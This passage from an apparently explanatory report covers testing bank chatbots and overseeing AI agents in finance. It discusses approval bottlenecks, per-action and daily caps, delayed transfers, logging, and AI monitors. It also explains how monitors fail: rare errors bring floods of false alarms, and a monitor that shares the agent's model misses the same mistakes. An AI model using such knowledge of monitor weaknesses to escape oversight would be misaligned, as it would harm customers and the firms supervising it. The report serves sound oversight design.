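Over 90% of the answers scored 4 or 5. The best ones were readable for a 9- or 10-year-old, while the original definitions required the reading level of a 14- to 16-year-old. But the experts' scores barely correlated with the automated ones. The main exception was some association between accuracy and closeness of meaning, possibly because the experts had the original definitions in front of them.

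Ahmed and colleagues conclude that thorough testing needs both experts and automated methods, because they measure different things. If a model improves on the original definition, an expert will credit the improvement, but the software will lower the score because the new definition differs from the original. Experts are poor judges of jargon because they already know what it means, whereas a readability formula doesn't depend on that knowledge. In a few cases, the text was easy to read but inaccurate, and the formula alone would have missed the errors.

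The second pilot tested how well consumers chose a savings account with the help of a page of questions and answers, a chatbot, or both. The chatbot's answers came from a language model, and participants could only ask it questions from a fixed list. Those who had only the chatbot chose the right account less often than the other two groups. Few people used the chatbot much, but even those who did were less likely to choose correctly than people with the question page.

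Participants who had seen the chatbot were nevertheless more likely to say they would use one for future financial decisions. A bank that relied on a satisfaction survey might have released it. An expert checking its answers one by one might also have missed the problem, since people can choose badly after reading accurate answers.

These results come from old models, and a chatbot that lets people type their own questions might do better. Ahmed and colleagues call the findings exploratory and specific to their context. The pilots are more useful for deciding how to test chatbots than for judging how good chatbots are. They suggest a bank should have experts check for false statements, use software to check readability across thousands of answers, and track whether customers make better choices.

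Mills notes that language models may answer similar questions differently, so testers should also ask the same question in several wordings. Reviewers should also check whether the system should have answered at all, which BCG warns they tend to forget when they check accuracy. For example, a bank's chatbot might correctly explain how to transfer a pension even though the bank had told it to leave that subject to an adviser.

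### When agents act faster than people can approve

Suppose a bank's AI agents carry out 2,000 actions an hour, such as refunding fees, updating records and moving payments. At one minute each, approving them all would take more than 33 people working without a break. If the bank employs two, they can either review 6% of the actions or approve them all, spending less than four seconds on each.

Deciding which actions a person should review is therefore a large part of overseeing agents. *AI and Human Oversight* proposes that a person take part in decisions where the risk is medium or high, and monitor the system where it is low. It considers fraud detection suited to monitoring because people can step in without slowing it down. But a bank that wrongly freezes an account can leave a customer unable to pay her rent, so a fast process is not necessarily low-risk. Mills adds a second test, whether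 the firm can reverse the action. Neither test shows whether a person's approval would help, which still depends on the reviewers' workload.

A firm can set limits in advance on the actions an agent takes without human approval. Mills describes the authority an agent needs as a bounded, revocable mandate. Besides a limit on each action, the agent needs daily caps on the total amount and on the number of customers it can affect. With only a £50 limit per refund, an agent that misreads the refund policy can make 4,000 wrong refunds in an afternoon and give away £200,000. The payment system should enforce the caps, because an agent that misreads a policy can also misread written limits.

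Firms can make more actions reversible by delaying them. If a bank holds transfers to new recipients for four hours, staff or the customer can cancel a mistaken one before the money leaves. But the delay may make an urgent payment late, and reversing a transaction doesn't undo everything that followed from it. If an AI agent wrongly takes money from a customer's current account and she misses a mortgage payment as a result, the bank can return the money, but the missed payment may stay on her credit record.

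Logs let people reconstruct what happened. Mills wants them to show an agent's authority, its actions and their outcomes, so that customers can get redress. A useful log would also record which version of the model acted and what information it had when it did. Otherwise, a bank may know that its agent closed a customer's account but not whether the cause was a faulty model, a wrong address or the customer's own instruction. This record is more important for models that keep learning after release, which Mills notes are especially hard to audit. Logs can prevent problems only if somebody reads them, so they work best with random audits or automatic alerts.

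The remaining option is to have another AI system monitor the agents. BCG points out that such monitors are fast, can check everything, and do not fear the consequences of escalating a problem. But like human reviewers, they can raise far more false alarms than real ones when errors are rare. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions raises 1,089 alerts, of which only 90 are correct. At three minutes per alert, checking them takes about 54 hours of staff time a day, and because about 11 in 12 alerts are false, staff will be tempted to dismiss the real ones too. If the monitor blocks actions without waiting for human review, it holds up 999 correct ones every day.

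A monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses. If both use the same model and that model misreads a clause in a savings contract, the monitor will approve the mistake it is supposed to catch. The common points of failure that Mills fears across the financial system can thus arise inside a single firm. A 90% catch rate in tests is weak evidence that a monitor will catch errors of this kind. A monitor built on a different model, or a simple rule that compares each payment with its invoice, is less likely to fail in the same cases as the agent.

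BCG suggests that a system could also rate its own confidence, with low ratings triggering human review. This helps only if the ratings are accurate, and Sargeant and colleagues note that neural networks can make good predictions but still give inaccurate estimates of how likely those predictions are to be right. Ahmed and colleagues say that a firm would have to validate a language model for the task before using it to judge another model's answers, and would probably still need some manual review.

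Firms can test monitors much as they test people, by regularly planting faulty actions that the payment system will not carry out. Firms need to continue these tests after release, because a lack of alerts can mean either that the agents are making no mistakes or that the monitor has stopped working.
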